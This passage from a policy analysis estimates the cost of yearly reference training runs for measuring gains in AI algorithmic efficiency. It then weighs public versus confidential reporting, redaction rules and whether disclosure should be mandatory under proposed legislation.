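A recent AI chip such as Nvidia's H100 can do about 1e15 FLOP a second at peak in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilisation it does 4e14, so a run of 1e24 FLOP takes about 690,000 chip-hours. At $2 an hour, the rental price DeepSeek assumed in its own cost estimate, the run costs about $1.4 million. With 10,000 chips, it takes about three days.

A flagship model trained with 5e26 FLOP would cost about $700 million at the same price, so the reference run adds 0.2% to that. The reference run would cost about $2.8 million at 20% utilisation and about $0.9 million at 60%, the range that Erben and colleagues consider typical of large runs.

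| Runs in a year | Compute (FLOP) | Cost | Share of a 5e26 flagship |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at 1e24 | 1e24 | $1.4 million | 0.2% |
| One each at 1e22, 1e23 and 1e24 | 1.11e24 | $1.5 million | 0.2% |
| One at 1e24, and the two smaller runs every quarter | 1.44e24 | $2.0 million | 0.3% |
| The same, with five trials of each smaller run every quarter | 3.2e24 | $4.4 million | 0.6% |
| All three runs every quarter | 4.44e24 | $6.2 million | 0.9% |
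| One each at 1e22, 1e23, 1e24 and 1e26 | 1.01e26 | $140 million | 20% |

Adding the two smaller budgets to a run at 1e24 FLOP takes only 11% more compute and lets the developer learn whether the gain changes with scale. A run at 1e26 takes 100 times as much compute as the run at 1e24. The smallest company that would have to file quarterly summaries under the FRONTIER Act spends $1 billion on AI development in three years. The five-trial design would cost about 1.3% of that, while a yearly run at 1e26 would cost more than 40%.

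The expensive run would make the prediction more accurate. In the earlier example, a developer measures gains of 4 at 1e22 FLOP and 5 at 1e24, each with a possible error of 10%. If the gain follows a power law, the predicted gain for a flagship of 5e26 FLOP ranges from about 4.6 to 9.7. If the developer also measures a gain of 6.25 at 1e26, with the same possible error, extrapolating from the two largest runs narrows the range to between 5.7 and 8.0. The added accuracy may be worth $140 million to a developer about to train a flagship. It would be much less useful to a government that wants to know whether the gain is growing faster than last year, because the developer makes the same extrapolation each time and much of the error cancels in the comparison.

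Developers could provide a data point at a larger compute budget, without paying for a separate reference run, by using a model they trained for other reasons. Chan and colleagues accept that estimates from existing runs can be informative even if they are incomplete. Many developers sell smaller versions of their flagship models, and a rule could allow one of these as an extra data point if the model was trained with the current recipe and the developer had recorded all of its compute, including any teacher model's.

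These figures leave out staff time. Engineers would have to adapt each year's recipe to smaller models, keep the old training code working and prepare the records. They would also have to scale down reinforcement learning, and nobody has published a reliable way to do that. For a leading company, taking good engineers away from other work may cost more than the chips.

### Who should see the figure

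Publishing the figure lets outside researchers compare it with released models and notice inconsistencies. It also gives companies a reason to look fast, and may show rivals who is ahead. If the report is confidential, a regulator can ask for details that no company would publish, such as the FLOP count and the tuning logs. The public then has to trust the regulator to understand them, which is a significant assumption because so few people work in the EU's evaluation unit.

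An industry aggregate only partly protects individual companies' figures. Khan estimates that the US has roughly five frontier labs. If four of them published their own figures and a regulator published the average of all five, anyone could calculate the fifth. An average also conceals a change at one company, so a regulator watching for acceleration needs each company's figures even if it publishes only a combined one. For a capability threshold, a regulator could publish the lowest compute figure, rounded and without the company's name.

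Chan and colleagues recommend that governments build systems for confidential reporting, possibly with industry-wide aggregates. They suggest starting with measures such as how companies divide their compute and what share of research spending goes to compute, but they don't include compute efficiency. The same system could also collect the results of a reference run, and the figures on compute use would help officials judge whether a faster gain in algorithmic efficiency came from more experiments.

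According to Khan, an enforceable disclosure rule needs defined fields with a set level of detail, a schedule, a place to file, someone to settle disputes over redactions, and a complete confidential copy so that the regulator can check what the public version leaves out. OpenAI's proposal names the report but specifies none of these. The FRONTIER Act is more specific in that it would let a company remove trade secrets from its published reports, but require it to describe and justify each redaction and send the Under Secretary the full text.

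For a reference run, this could mean that the company publishes the yearly gain at each budget, along with the target and the number of trials. The regulator would also receive the FLOP counts by category, the results of every trial and a description of any method the company left out. An independent evaluator could inspect the recipe at the company's offices, so that no copy has to leave. The bill already requires the largest developers to give a licensed verification organisation access to unredacted records and staff, but that right covers only records that exist, and a developer that had never run the test would have no results to show.

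### Whether to make reporting compulsory

IFP asks companies to publish an efficiency breakdown but doesn't recommend requiring it by law. It would limit compulsory public disclosure to how companies manage risk, for example through published frameworks. Its conditions for near-term policy include that the policy should cost little even if the risks turn out to be small, and that it should not systematically disadvantage more cautious companies. A reference run easily meets the first condition. Voluntary reporting may not meet the second, because a company that publishes a high figure attracts scrutiny that a silent rival avoids.

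IFP's position is also hard to reconcile with its own plan for pacing AI research. It wants CAISI to draw up risk thresholds in advance, and companies to have incentives to move resources towards safety and wider use if they cross one. It asks whether pacing should apply to research above a certain speed. If a threshold did concern speed, a company's measured rate of progress would be part of managing risk, and IFP's reason for keeping reporting voluntary would no longer apply. If reporting stayed voluntary, a company close to the threshold could stop publishing its rate.

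A better argument against an immediate mandate is that nobody has tried the protocol. OpenAI's proposal would have developers report their progress towards AI that improves itself, and would leave CAISI to work out how to measure it. Khan objects that such a duty can't bind anyone until the measurement exists, and cites a law on reporting cyber incidents that Congress passed in 2022. Four years later, there was still no settled definition of a critical incident that companies must report.

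A compute-equivalent gain is far easier to define than AI that improves itself, but the definition still requires decisions about data, trials and teacher models, which companies would dispute. A year or two of voluntary tests under one protocol would show which of those decisions matter. Legislators could pass the reporting duty before the tests begin and apply penalties only once the protocol had worked. The FRONTIER Act's maximum fine for reporting violations, $1 million a day, would exceed the cost of a 1e24 FLOP run within two days, so companies would have little financial reason to skip the test.

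A duty to keep records could begin before the rest of the rule, because a recipe that a company has deleted can't be recovered later. Developers could be required to keep the code, settings and data lists behind each flagship model, along with one smaller model trained the same way. Even with 90 billion parameters, a model trained with 1e24 FLOP takes up only about 180 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, which fits on a laptop. The FRONTIER Act would already require companies to keep redacted information for at least five years.
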